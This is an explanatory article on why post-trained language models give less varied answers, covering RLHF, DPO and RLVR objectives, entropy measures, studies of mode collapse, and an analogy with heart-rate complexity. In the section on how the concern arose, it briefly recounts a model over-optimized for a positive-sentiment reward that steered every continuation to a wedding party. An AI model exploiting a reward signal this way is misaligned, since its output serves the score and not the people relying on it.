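# Loss of Output Variety in Tuned Language Models as a Sign of Lost Capability or Judgment

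## What tuning does to a model's outputs, and the question it raises

Developers build a large language model, a program that continues text, in two broad phases. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it follows instructions, suits human preferences and solves problems correctly. Models usually give less varied answers after post-training. When the same question is repeated many times, the replies resemble each other more, sometimes word for word. Researchers call a large loss of variety "diversity collapse", or "mode collapse" in older writing. The loss may only mean that the model has settled on better answers. It may also be a sign that the model reasons worse, judges its own answers less well, or adapts less well than it could have.

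### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the answer. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers, and a different token early on can change everything after it.

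Users can change how tokens are drawn without changing the model, most commonly by setting the temperature, a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely token, and at zero the program always picks it. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often.

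Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at a single step. If token *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose only four words could come next. If each has a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If one word has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the favoured word contributes about 0.04 bits and the others about 0.07 each, so the entropy is about 0.24 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the two entropies are 1.39 and 0.17.) The entropy is the same whether the favoured word is right or wrong.

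Output diversity, unlike token entropy, measures how much complete answers to the same prompt differ from one another. A model can have a fair amount of token entropy because it can word each sentence of a story in many ways, yet end every story the same way.

### What each kind of training changes

A base model has learned only to continue text, which makes it awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to write about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

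Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. The model still predicts the next token, but now it trains on example answers that show the desired behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for the field in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations.

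Their next steps were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked several model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then let the language model answer new prompts, scored the answers with the reward model, and used an algorithm called PPO to make high-scoring answers more likely. In its standard form, the training maximises

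$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, normally the one that SFT produced. The KL term is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the reference, and β sets its weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model among answers that the reward model can score accurately, and it preserves diversity by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. So the designers of these methods expected narrowing and had a tool against it.

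The same authors proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which dispenses with the separate reward model. DPO takes pairs of answers, one preferred (*y*_w) and one rejected (*y*_l), and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. RLHF and DPO together go by the name of preference tuning.

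Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is correct, so the reward at this step doesn't depend on human preferences.

Developers now commonly run these methods one after another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the sequence for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty. The developers also trained versions by reinforcement learning from the base model, without SFT or DPO. "Tuned model" can therefore refer to models trained in quite different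 ways, and a finding about one recipe may not hold for another.

### How the concern arose

On 8 November 2022, janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which drew wide attention on the forum LessWrong. The post compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer, and it often gave the most likely next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Changing the prompt often changed which number the tuned model favoured, but it nearly always favoured a particular number.

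The same thing happened in longer texts. janus had text-davinci-002 continue a comic story, written in the clipped style of the message board 4chan, about a Google chatbot that hires a lawyer. In sample after sample, the narrator left soon after the story began. janus doubted that the model was simply repeating a pattern from its tuning data, because that data probably contained little that resembled the story. janus also passed on an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, whose team had once trained a model too hard to maximize a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's continuations ended up at a wedding party.

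Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the answers had spread out. But the loss of variety depended heavily on the prompt. When janus formatted the request for a number as a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 gave a fairly flat distribution, flatter than davinci's. Tuning had therefore not removed the model's ability to produce an even spread.

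The post originally blamed RLHF in both its title and its text. Eleven days later, janus withdrew that claim in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* because several credible sources had reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI's documentation later confirmed this. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that text-davinci-002 came from SFT on human demonstrations and highly scored model samples, and that only its successor, text-davinci-003, came from RLHF. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. A commenter on the correction relayed a remark by Jan Leike of OpenAI that the highly scored samples came from a mix of previously trained models, some of which may have been trained with RLHF. In a footnote, janus conceded another weakness in the comparison: davinci was probably not the base model from which OpenAI had made text-davinci-002.

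In March 2023 a follow-up post, also from Conjecture, compared both tuned models with code-davinci-002, the more likely base model. The fixation on 97 did not recur in the RLHF model. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models, and davinci too wrote stories in which the narrator soon left. The post concluded that the phenomenon was less clear-cut than the forum believed, and that there was no strong argument that RLHF caused more of it than other fine-tuning did. This evidence was also thin. Two of the four prompts imitated computer sessions, the format in which janus had found the tuned model's numbers evenly spread. One reader also objected that next-token entropy could miss repetition that shows only across whole texts, as with the wedding parties.

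Open models have since made cleaner comparisons possible. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probability of each integer, rather than estimating it from samples, for 15 pairs of base models and their developers' instruction-tuned versions. In all 15 pairs, the tuned version's probabilities were less even. Ansari measured this by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. For Google's gemma-3-4b, with a range of 1 to 30, the distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, practically the maximum, and in one set-up the tuned model put a probability of 1.000 on 17. The pairs share developers and training lineages, so they are not independent confirmations, but the direction of the change is hard to doubt.

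The 2023 dispute over RLHF also looks different now that the loss of variety has been measured at each stage of tuning. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had models draw repeatedly from simple distributions stated in the prompt, such as a fair coin. For OLMo-2, an earlier model in the Olmo line, the average distance from the target distribution was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. The distance also rose, from 0.20 to 0.45, in a Mistral model whose published recipe includes SFT but no RLHF. On tasks of this kind, then, the narrowing can occur without RLHF, and every stage of tuning can add to it.

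Meanwhile, the worry had spread beyond random numbers. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a note on the website of the writer Gwern, blames the loss of variety for monotonous creative writing, for making it less useful to sample many answers in search of a correct one, and for undermining attempts to simulate varied human populations. It also suggests that developers tolerate the problem because each answer looks better on its own, and the sameness is apparent only to someone who reads many of them.

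### What might be lost

Tuning is meant to narrow a model's outputs to some extent. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about it but not repeat it in half of its answers. A base model that imitates its sources faithfully might do so, and training that removes the error also removes variety. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes this kind of narrowing from collapse in RLVR. It treats moving probability from failed attempts to successful ones as successful learning, and defines collapse as a shrinking range of methods among the successful attempts alone. It measures that range by converting entropy into an effective number of methods. Four correct methods count as 4 if they are equally likely, but as about 1.2 if one is used 97% of the time and the others 1% each.

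A harmful loss could take several forms, including a loss of capability, where the tuned model can no longer solve a problem that the base model could solve at least sometimes. Researchers test for this by drawing many answers and checking whether any is right. Repetitive output alone does not establish it. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of requests for a random integer from 1 to 100, yet could describe target distributions almost perfectly when asked for the whole distribution in one reply. This took little knowledge, because the prompt had already stated the targets. A result on opinion surveys is stronger evidence, because the prompt did not give the answer. GPT-4o's direct estimate of how Americans had responded was about twice as close to the real figures as the total from many simulated respondents (a distance of 0.22 against 0.46), so the model had information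 that sampling one answer at a time failed to bring out.

Judgment is a separate matter, and covers whether a model's confidence matches its chances of being right, whether it hedges when it should, and whether it treats a question with several good answers as having several. For example, a model might identify a rash as eczema in all of a hundred samples. That uniformity is justified if such answers are right 99% of the time, but if they are right 60% of the time, anyone who takes agreement between samples as certainty will trust the answer too much. A model that replied every time that the rash was probably eczema and possibly psoriasis would be just as uniform, but its judgment could be excellent.

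Adaptivity is a model's capacity to change, both in response to new information in the prompt and through further training. When Jang and colleagues reversed a 70/30 target to 30/70, the model switched from repeating the first option to repeating the second, so it responded to the instruction but never produced the requested mixture. In further training, the common kind of reinforcement learning compares several sampled answers to the same problem, so it has nothing to compare when the samples are nearly identical. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports this failure after prolonged SFT.

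People who call narrowing a warning sign of any of these losses may be making claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that models whose outputs have become less varied also tend to do worse on some test. Comparing models before and after tuning can support this claim, but the narrowing and the worse results may have a common cause, such as too many passes over a small set of examples.

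A stronger claim is that narrowing predicts the loss, so that a developer who measures it now can learn something about later performance that they would not otherwise know. Narrowing would then be what physiologists call a marker, a measurement that helps them infer a hidden state or a future outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome. They have long studied heartbeat variability as a marker. A marker still has to work on new cases and provide information beyond that given by simpler measurements, such as the model's current accuracy.

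The strongest claim is that narrower outputs cause the loss of capability or judgment. If so, keeping outputs varied during training should prevent that loss, and restoring variety afterwards might reverse it. Testing this means changing variety while holding the rest of training as constant as possible, which is difficult because most methods that change variety also change what the model learns.

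## Theory: why tuning narrows outputs and what low entropy implies

Reward training can narrow a model's outputs even if the model keeps everything it learned in pretraining. The RLHF objective rewards good answers and penalises departures from a reference model. Its exact solution is usually narrower than the model that training started from.

### The optimum of training with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, with the sums running over all possible answers *y*, the objective is

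$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the best π, define a new distribution that multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward and putting the result back into the objective gives

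$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum.

Suppose that a base model gives two answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that the reward model scores the first answer 0.1 higher. (Assume too, for simplicity, that the base model is the reference.) If β is 0.05, the exponential multiplies the odds on the first answer by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 11 to 1. Other values of β give very different results from the same rewards:

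| | First answer | Second answer | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 40% | 0.97 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 62% | 38% | 0.96 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Optimum, β = 0.05 | 92% | 8% | 0.41 |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 99.997% | 0.003% | less than 0.001 |

Anyone who knew the rewards and β could reverse this calculation by dividing out the exponential, which would recover the original 60 to 40 split. Entropy can therefore fall a lot without the model losing any knowledge. But the formula gives only the probabilities that ideal training would reach on the training prompts. It does not describe how training changes the network's weights or how the model will answer prompts unlike those in training. Real training could narrow the outputs and also damage the model's knowledge, and entropy alone would not reveal the damage.

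Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this formula, so under ideal conditions DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. Ordinary SFT uses no reward. It moves the variety of the model's outputs towards that of the example answers, so narrowing may come from examples that resemble each other or from too many passes over them.

### Why the optimum is usually narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined what this training method would produce with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimisation. They concluded that under common settings the optimum itself concentrates on one kind of answer, so better training would only bring the model closer to that narrow optimum.

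One cause is a weak penalty. Differences in reward have an exponential effect on probability, and the penalty's coefficient, β, is often as small as 0.001. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, it ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Several good answers can all remain likely only if their rewards differ by no more than a few multiples of β. A reward model that scores essays or jokes on a continuous scale will rarely give several answers scores that close.

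A different problem arises in RLVR, where correct answers typically get a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. Equal rewards cancel out of the formula, so correct answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, whatever the value of β. For example, a base model might solve a problem by a common method 45% of the time, solve it by a rare method 5% of the time, and otherwise fail. At the optimum, with a small β, the failures vanish and the two methods take 90% and 10%. Total entropy falls from 1.23 to 0.47 bits, but the ratio between the methods is still nine to one, and the rare method is now twice as common. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. By a milder standard it is not a failure, because training has only removed errors.

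Researchers had often blamed the narrowing of outputs on the direction of the KL penalty. The usual "reverse" KL averages over answers from the model being trained, while "forward" KL averages over answers from the reference model. A common intuition is that reverse KL settles on one peak of a distribution and forward KL covers them all. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from fitting simple curves to complicated distributions and need not hold for flexible models such as language models. Under either penalty, equally rewarded answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

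They also tested the formula in a small simulation. One good answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, while another had a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. The formula predicts that the favourite will switch from the first answer to the second as β falls below 0.132. In the simulation, it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

The same team then trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already produced more often. This is more collapse than the formula predicts, since at the optimum the model would keep its original ratio of 1s to 2s, and no run should have settled on 2. Chance is a plausible explanation, because a number that happens to come up more often early in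 training is reinforced more, which makes it come up even more often.

Next, the researchers gave a bonus to good answers that were rare in the base model, just large enough to cancel the base model's preference. For the two methods above, with β at 0.05, the bonus for the rarer method would be about 0.11. Many runs now produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and were still right nearly every time. So the model was capable of an even spread, and changing the reward was enough to produce it.

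On open-ended requests, the standard method did much less harm. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a smaller chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a learned reward. The average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one common algorithm and to 3.88 with another, both changes well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety of wording rose. At the optimum, the mathematics allows the collapse that the title *Designed to Mode Collapse* describes, but training runs stop before reaching it, and how much they narrow outputs along the way varies with the task.

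Some developers drop the KL penalty, as Olmo 3's did for RLVR. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the penalty only counteracts it. In its analysis of idealised training, the log-odds between two outcomes shift in proportion to the difference in their rewards. If nothing opposes this shift, an outcome with even a slightly higher reward eventually gets almost all the probability.

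*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that was possible under the reference model keeps a probability above zero. The mathematics is correct in both papers, but they differ on what counts as collapse. For anyone sampling answers from the model, a probability of one in 10⁴³ is effectively zero. The proof does support the narrower claim that an ideal penalty suppresses alternatives without eliminating them.

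Narrowness also does not always show up in practice. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines mode collapse as outputs that resemble each other more than the target's do. By that definition, some combinations of model and dataset instead produce outputs that are more varied than the target's.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

The rewards in preference tuning come from human judgments, which may themselves favour the answers to which the base model assigns the highest probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They draw on findings in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

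Their model splits the reward into the true quality of the answer and a bonus for familiarity, using the base model's log-probability as the measure of familiarity:

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

(The full version adds a noise term.) Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

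Any positive α raises the base probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer. For example, two equally good jokes with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would keep those probabilities without the bias. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.05, the power is 5, and the probabilities become about 0.88 and 0.12. The bias therefore breaks ties, which the previous argument left unchanged, in favour of the most conventional answer. Estimating the reward more carefully would not help, because a perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' bias.

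Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure familiarity and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

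An effect in this direction seems real, but how much it explains is uncertain for two reasons. First, equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and if base models also assign higher probability to clear prose, part of α reflects quality that raters were right to reward. Second, *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't predict the amount of narrowing by inserting 0.57 directly into the exponent.

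Typicality bias also can't explain narrowing in RLVR, where a program checks the answers, or in SFT on human demonstrations. The bias could affect SFT indirectly when developers train on model samples that people rated highly, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on high-scoring samples approximates training towards a distribution concentrated on high-reward outputs.

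In both theories, tuning narrows the model's outputs without removing the base model's alternatives. Zhang and colleagues report that asking a tuned model for several answers with their probabilities restores much of the variety, as we would expect if the knowledge had survived.

### Low entropy and responsiveness to the situation

Narrowing need not mean that a model has lost knowledge, but it might mean that the model has become rigid. Low entropy on one prompt is not enough to tell, because a completely rigid model and a perfectly responsive one can both have it. Suppose there are four equally common situations and four possible answers, with a different answer fitting each situation. Three policies, or rules for choosing an answer, show the difference between entropy and responsiveness. The first always picks the fitting answer, the second guesses at random, and the third gives the same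 answer every time.

Let *X* be the situation and *Y* the answer. Per-prompt entropy, written *H*(*Y*|*X*), is the spread of answers within one situation, averaged over all four. Overall entropy, *H*(*Y*), is the spread after pooling the answers from all situations. The difference between them is the mutual information,

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

which measures how strongly the answer depends on the situation. In bits, the three policies compare as follows:

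| Policy | Per-prompt entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ | Overall entropy $H(Y)$ | Mutual information $I(X;Y)$ | Share of answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fitting answer | 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Random guess | 2 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Always the same answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The fitting policy and the constant policy both have zero per-prompt entropy, although the fitting policy responds perfectly to the situation and the constant policy ignores it. The random policy has the highest per-prompt entropy but is no more responsive than the constant one. Asking a model the same question a hundred times measures only per-prompt entropy, the first column, so it cannot distinguish a model that recognises eczema from one that diagnoses every rash as eczema. Telling them apart requires a range of prompts with different correct answers.

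Mutual information measures how much answers depend on the situation, but not whether they are correct. A policy that consistently gave a different wrong answer for each situation would also score 2 bits. Checking correctness requires comparing the policy's answers with the correct ones.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models that act as agents, applies the same decomposition to the reasoning text that models write before acting. It identifies a failure called template collapse, in which the reasoning varies from sample to sample but no longer depends on the input. Entropy stays high throughout, so a developer who watched only entropy would miss the failure. The random policy in the table is the extreme case. The fitting policy has low per-prompt entropy and high mutual information, a combination that *RAGEN-2* classes as "compressed", meaning faithful to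 the input but overly deterministic. It rates reasoning that is high on both measures as better. Whether that is right depends on the task. If a question has one correct answer, there is no reason to vary the answer, though a model might still benefit from having several ways to reach it.

### Zero entropy and the capacity to learn

The fitting policy does well as long as the situations and their fitting answers stay the same, but it is less clear that it could adapt if they changed. An online forum exchange on this question began with an essay that likened the collapse of entropy in reinforcement learning to the rigid habits people bring to therapy, such as a teacher's habit of answering every question in a voice of authority, even when unsure. A commenter objected that low entropy was not the real problem, because a teacher who used that voice exactly when it was appropriate would have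 zero entropy and could still be very flexible.

The essay's writer replied that such a teacher would be adapted but not adaptable. She functions well in her present environment, but if it changed, she might have no way to find out what now works. In the writer's example, she has two strategies. The usual one always succeeds, and the alternative, which she tries by accident about once in 50 times, always fails. Punishment gradually reduces her use of the alternative to one time in 1,000. Then conditions change, so that the usual strategy works only half the time and the alternative works every time, but she almost never tries it.

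The earlier punishment delays her next use of the alternative. When she tried it one time in 50, she had an even chance of using it within about 35 attempts. At one in 1,000, that takes about 693. Learning is also slow at first. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with two options, the average push towards the better one is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its current probability. That is about 0.02 before the punishment and 0.001 after it. If *p* were zero, the push would be zero too, because this kind of learning can only reinforce what the learner does.

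Training on stored samples has the same limit in a stricter form. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyses methods that draw a stock of answers from the reference model once and then train on that stock. It proves that even a perfect optimiser cannot recover good answers missing from the stock, and that more passes over the same samples don't help. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and developers store eight samples, there is a 99% chance that none of them is right, which leaves no correct answer to learn from. In practice, models can partly get around this limit because they use the same weights for all prompts, so a method learned on one problem may carry over to another. The gains still appear modest. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that models trained with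 RLVR could still solve about 93% to 99% of the questions that the base model could solve, but only a few new ones.

The commenter answered that exploration need not be random. A learner that tracks several hypotheses can pick the action from which it would learn most about them, and this choice is deterministic unless two actions tie. The teacher could follow a fixed rule, such as switching strategies after three failures in a row. Her usual strategy never fails under the old conditions, so she never switches. Under the new conditions it fails half the time, so she switches after 14 attempts on average. If she tried another strategy only by accident, with a one in 1,000 chance on each attempt, it would take 1,000 attempts on average. She adapts far sooner with the rule, even though her behaviour has zero entropy at every moment, given what has happened so far.

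By the end, the essay's writer accepted that an ideal reasoner would notice the failures and investigate, but held that current training does not make language models learn that way, and that people often don't either. The commenter accepted that low entropy does mean little learning in ordinary reinforcement learning, because such systems usually explore by acting at random and do not weigh competing hypotheses. But the commenter argued that this link depends on the method of exploration and is not a general law about adaptable systems.

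For language models, this separates adapting through further reinforcement learning from adapting to new information in a prompt. Very low entropy directly hinders further reinforcement learning, although how well it predicts later learning has to be measured. Responding to new information in a prompt involves no weight changes or random trials, so a model with zero entropy could do it perfectly, like the teacher with her rule, or fail to do it at all, like the constant policy.

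### The claim of a universal failure mode

In *Entropy Collapse* (December 2025), Truong and Truong make the much broader claim that loss of entropy is a "universal failure mode" of intelligent systems. They use it to explain why AI models degrade when trained on their own output, why ageing institutions become rigid and why populations lose genetic diversity. If they are right, low entropy in a tuned model would be a warning sign whatever the training method.

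They assume that a system has a range of possible states, that feedback strengthens the states that are already common or successful, and that the system's capacity to produce new states is limited. They say that when the feedback, α, is strong enough relative to the supply of novelty, β, entropy falls to a low level and cannot recover. (These are unrelated to the α and β above.) They add that intelligent systems must collapse only if feedback exceeds this threshold.

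The argument for the threshold is a sketch, and it has a gap. In it, the entropy-reducing effect of feedback grows without limit as feedback gets stronger, while the contribution of novelty stays bounded, so feedback must eventually outweigh novelty. But a system with *N* states has at most log *N* of entropy to lose, so the effect of feedback is bounded too, and limited novelty leads to low entropy only if the limit is low. Suppose a system has 100 states. At each step, feedback moves all the probability to the most common state, and novelty then spreads half of it evenly over all 100. Feedback is as strong as possible and novelty is bounded, yet entropy settles at about 4.3 bits out of a possible 6.6, equivalent to about 19 equally likely states.

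In the simulations, the limit was very low, with β at 0.003, and entropy did fall sharply once feedback passed a critical strength. To test whether the fall was permanent, Truong and Truong raised the supply of novelty fifteenfold for 50 steps and then returned it to its old value. Entropy rose and then fell again, which shows that a temporary boost has a temporary effect while the feedback remains as strong. They did not report what happens if the boost is kept up or the feedback is weakened. A developer can do the equivalent of either by changing the reward or the penalty.

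The weakest part of the claim is the step from low entropy to failure. By design, the simulations contain no agents, rewards or tasks, so nothing in them can succeed or fail at adapting. The link comes from the definition of entropy as the diversity of states a system can reach and use to adapt, which equates losing entropy with losing adaptability. The entropy researchers measure in a language model is a different quantity. A policy that always gives the fitting answer never fails, yet it has zero entropy on any single prompt.

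## Physiology: measuring the complexity of a heartbeat

Physiologists have long studied whether the way a measurement fluctuates can indicate how well the body adapts. In 1992 Lewis Lipsitz and Ary Goldberger, physicians at Harvard Medical School, proposed that healthy regulation produces irregular fluctuations across many time scales, and that ageing and disease simplify them. This became known as the loss-of-complexity hypothesis.

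Much of the evidence comes from the heartbeat. A portable recorder worn for a day captures about 100,000 intervals between beats. In a healthy person, these intervals keep changing, perhaps from 0.80 seconds to 0.84 and then to 0.78, even when the person is at rest and nothing is disturbing the rhythm. This irregularity conflicts with the classical view, which Goldberger explains in *Nonlinear Dynamics, Fractals, and Chaos Theory for Clinicians*, that the body's control systems should damp out disturbances and bring the heart to a steady rate.

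### Why feedback should produce irregularity

The proposed explanation is that many control processes act on the heart at once. Breathing speeds and slows the heart over a cycle of about five beats. Reflexes that steady blood pressure act over several seconds, while hormones, body temperature and the daily sleep-wake cycle act over minutes or hours. Each process also responds to the effects of the others, so the heart rate follows no single rhythm. Sturmberg, Bennett and colleagues (2015), in *The trajectory of life*, describe two ways this control could break down with age, either of which would leave a simpler pattern. Some of the processes may weaken or disappear, or the links between them may fail.

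The hypothesis also predicts that people with a simpler pattern will cope less well with stress. When a person stands up, for example, blood sinks towards the legs and a reflex must speed up the heart within seconds. If that reflex has weakened, the person may have a normal average heart rate when seated but feel faint on standing. A recording made while the person is sitting could still reveal the weakness, because the same reflex contributes to the fluctuations at rest. *Dynamics of stability* (Lipsitz, 2002) attributes these fluctuations to processes that keep the body ready to react.

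While the body reacts to stress, complexity normally falls because one response temporarily dominates. Lipsitz calls this "reactive tuning". Costa, Goldberger and Peng (2005), in *Multiscale entropy analysis of biological signals*, give the example of exercise, when the heart rate rises and its fluctuations shrink. They expect healthy people to show less complexity under stress than in ordinary conditions. A low reading could therefore be normal in someone who is running but a bad sign in someone at rest.

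This research assumes that complexity is linked to adaptability, and measuring a heartbeat does not prove it. Costa and colleagues list the link among the hypotheses that motivated their method. Sturmberg and colleagues distinguish the complexity of the body's regulation, which they consider poorly defined, from the complexity of a series of measurements, which researchers can calculate. They describe the connection between the two as plausible but still controversial. The hypothesis can at least be tested, because doctors can judge whether a patient is ill without measuring the complexity of the heartbeat. Truong and Truong's argument about entropy collapse lacked such a test, because their definition of entropy already included adaptability.

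A heartbeat can lose complexity by becoming too regular or too random. In some patients with severe heart failure, in which the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs, the heart rate rises and falls about once a minute, in time with a cyclic pattern of breathing. In atrial fibrillation, disordered electrical activity in the heart's upper chambers makes the lower chambers beat at erratic intervals. Goldberger considers both patterns a breakdown of healthy control, and a recent review, Nataraj and Hemmati's *Harnessing Nonlinear Mechanics to Transform Medical Diagnostics* (2025), still states the hypothesis this way. A measure of complexity therefore has to score a healthy heartbeat above both a perfectly regular one and a completely random one.

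### Why standard deviation is not enough

The simplest measure of variability is the standard deviation, which shows how far the intervals typically lie from their average. It ignores their order. Delgado-Bonal and Marshak (2019), in *Approximate Entropy and Sample Entropy*, illustrate this with two series of 20 digits:

- 01010101010101010101
- 01101000110111100010

Each series contains ten zeros and ten ones, so both have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. But the alternating series is easy to continue, while the other has no obvious pattern. Shuffling the digits of either series would leave its standard deviation unchanged.

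The same thing happens with real hearts. Goldberger shows recordings from a healthy person and a patient with severe heart failure that have nearly the same average and variance. The healthy recording fluctuates irregularly, while the patient's rises and falls in slow waves. *Aging induced loss of complexity and dedifferentiation* (Sleimen-Malkoun, Temprado and Hong, 2014) reports that Lipsitz and Goldberger's original work found a trend towards regularity with age and disease that variance-based measures had missed. The amount of variability and its structure can also change independently as people age.

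### Sample entropy

Sample entropy takes order into account by measuring how often stretches of a series that look alike continue in the same way. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a pattern length, *m*, usually two intervals, and a tolerance, *r*, often 15% of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 100 milliseconds, two intervals match when they differ by no more than 15 milliseconds.
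2. Compare every pattern of length *m* with every other, and count the pairs that match at each position. Call this number *B*.
3. Extend the patterns in those pairs by one interval and count the pairs that still match. Call this number *A*.
4. Divide *A* by *B* and take the negative natural logarithm:

$$\mathrm{SampEn}=-\ln\frac{A}{B}$$

The ratio *A*/*B* estimates the chance that two stretches that have matched so far will also match at the next beat. If 40 pairs match and 20 still match one beat later, sample entropy is 0.69. If 36 still match, sample entropy is 0.11, because the series is more predictable. For a perfect metronome, every match continues, so sample entropy is zero.

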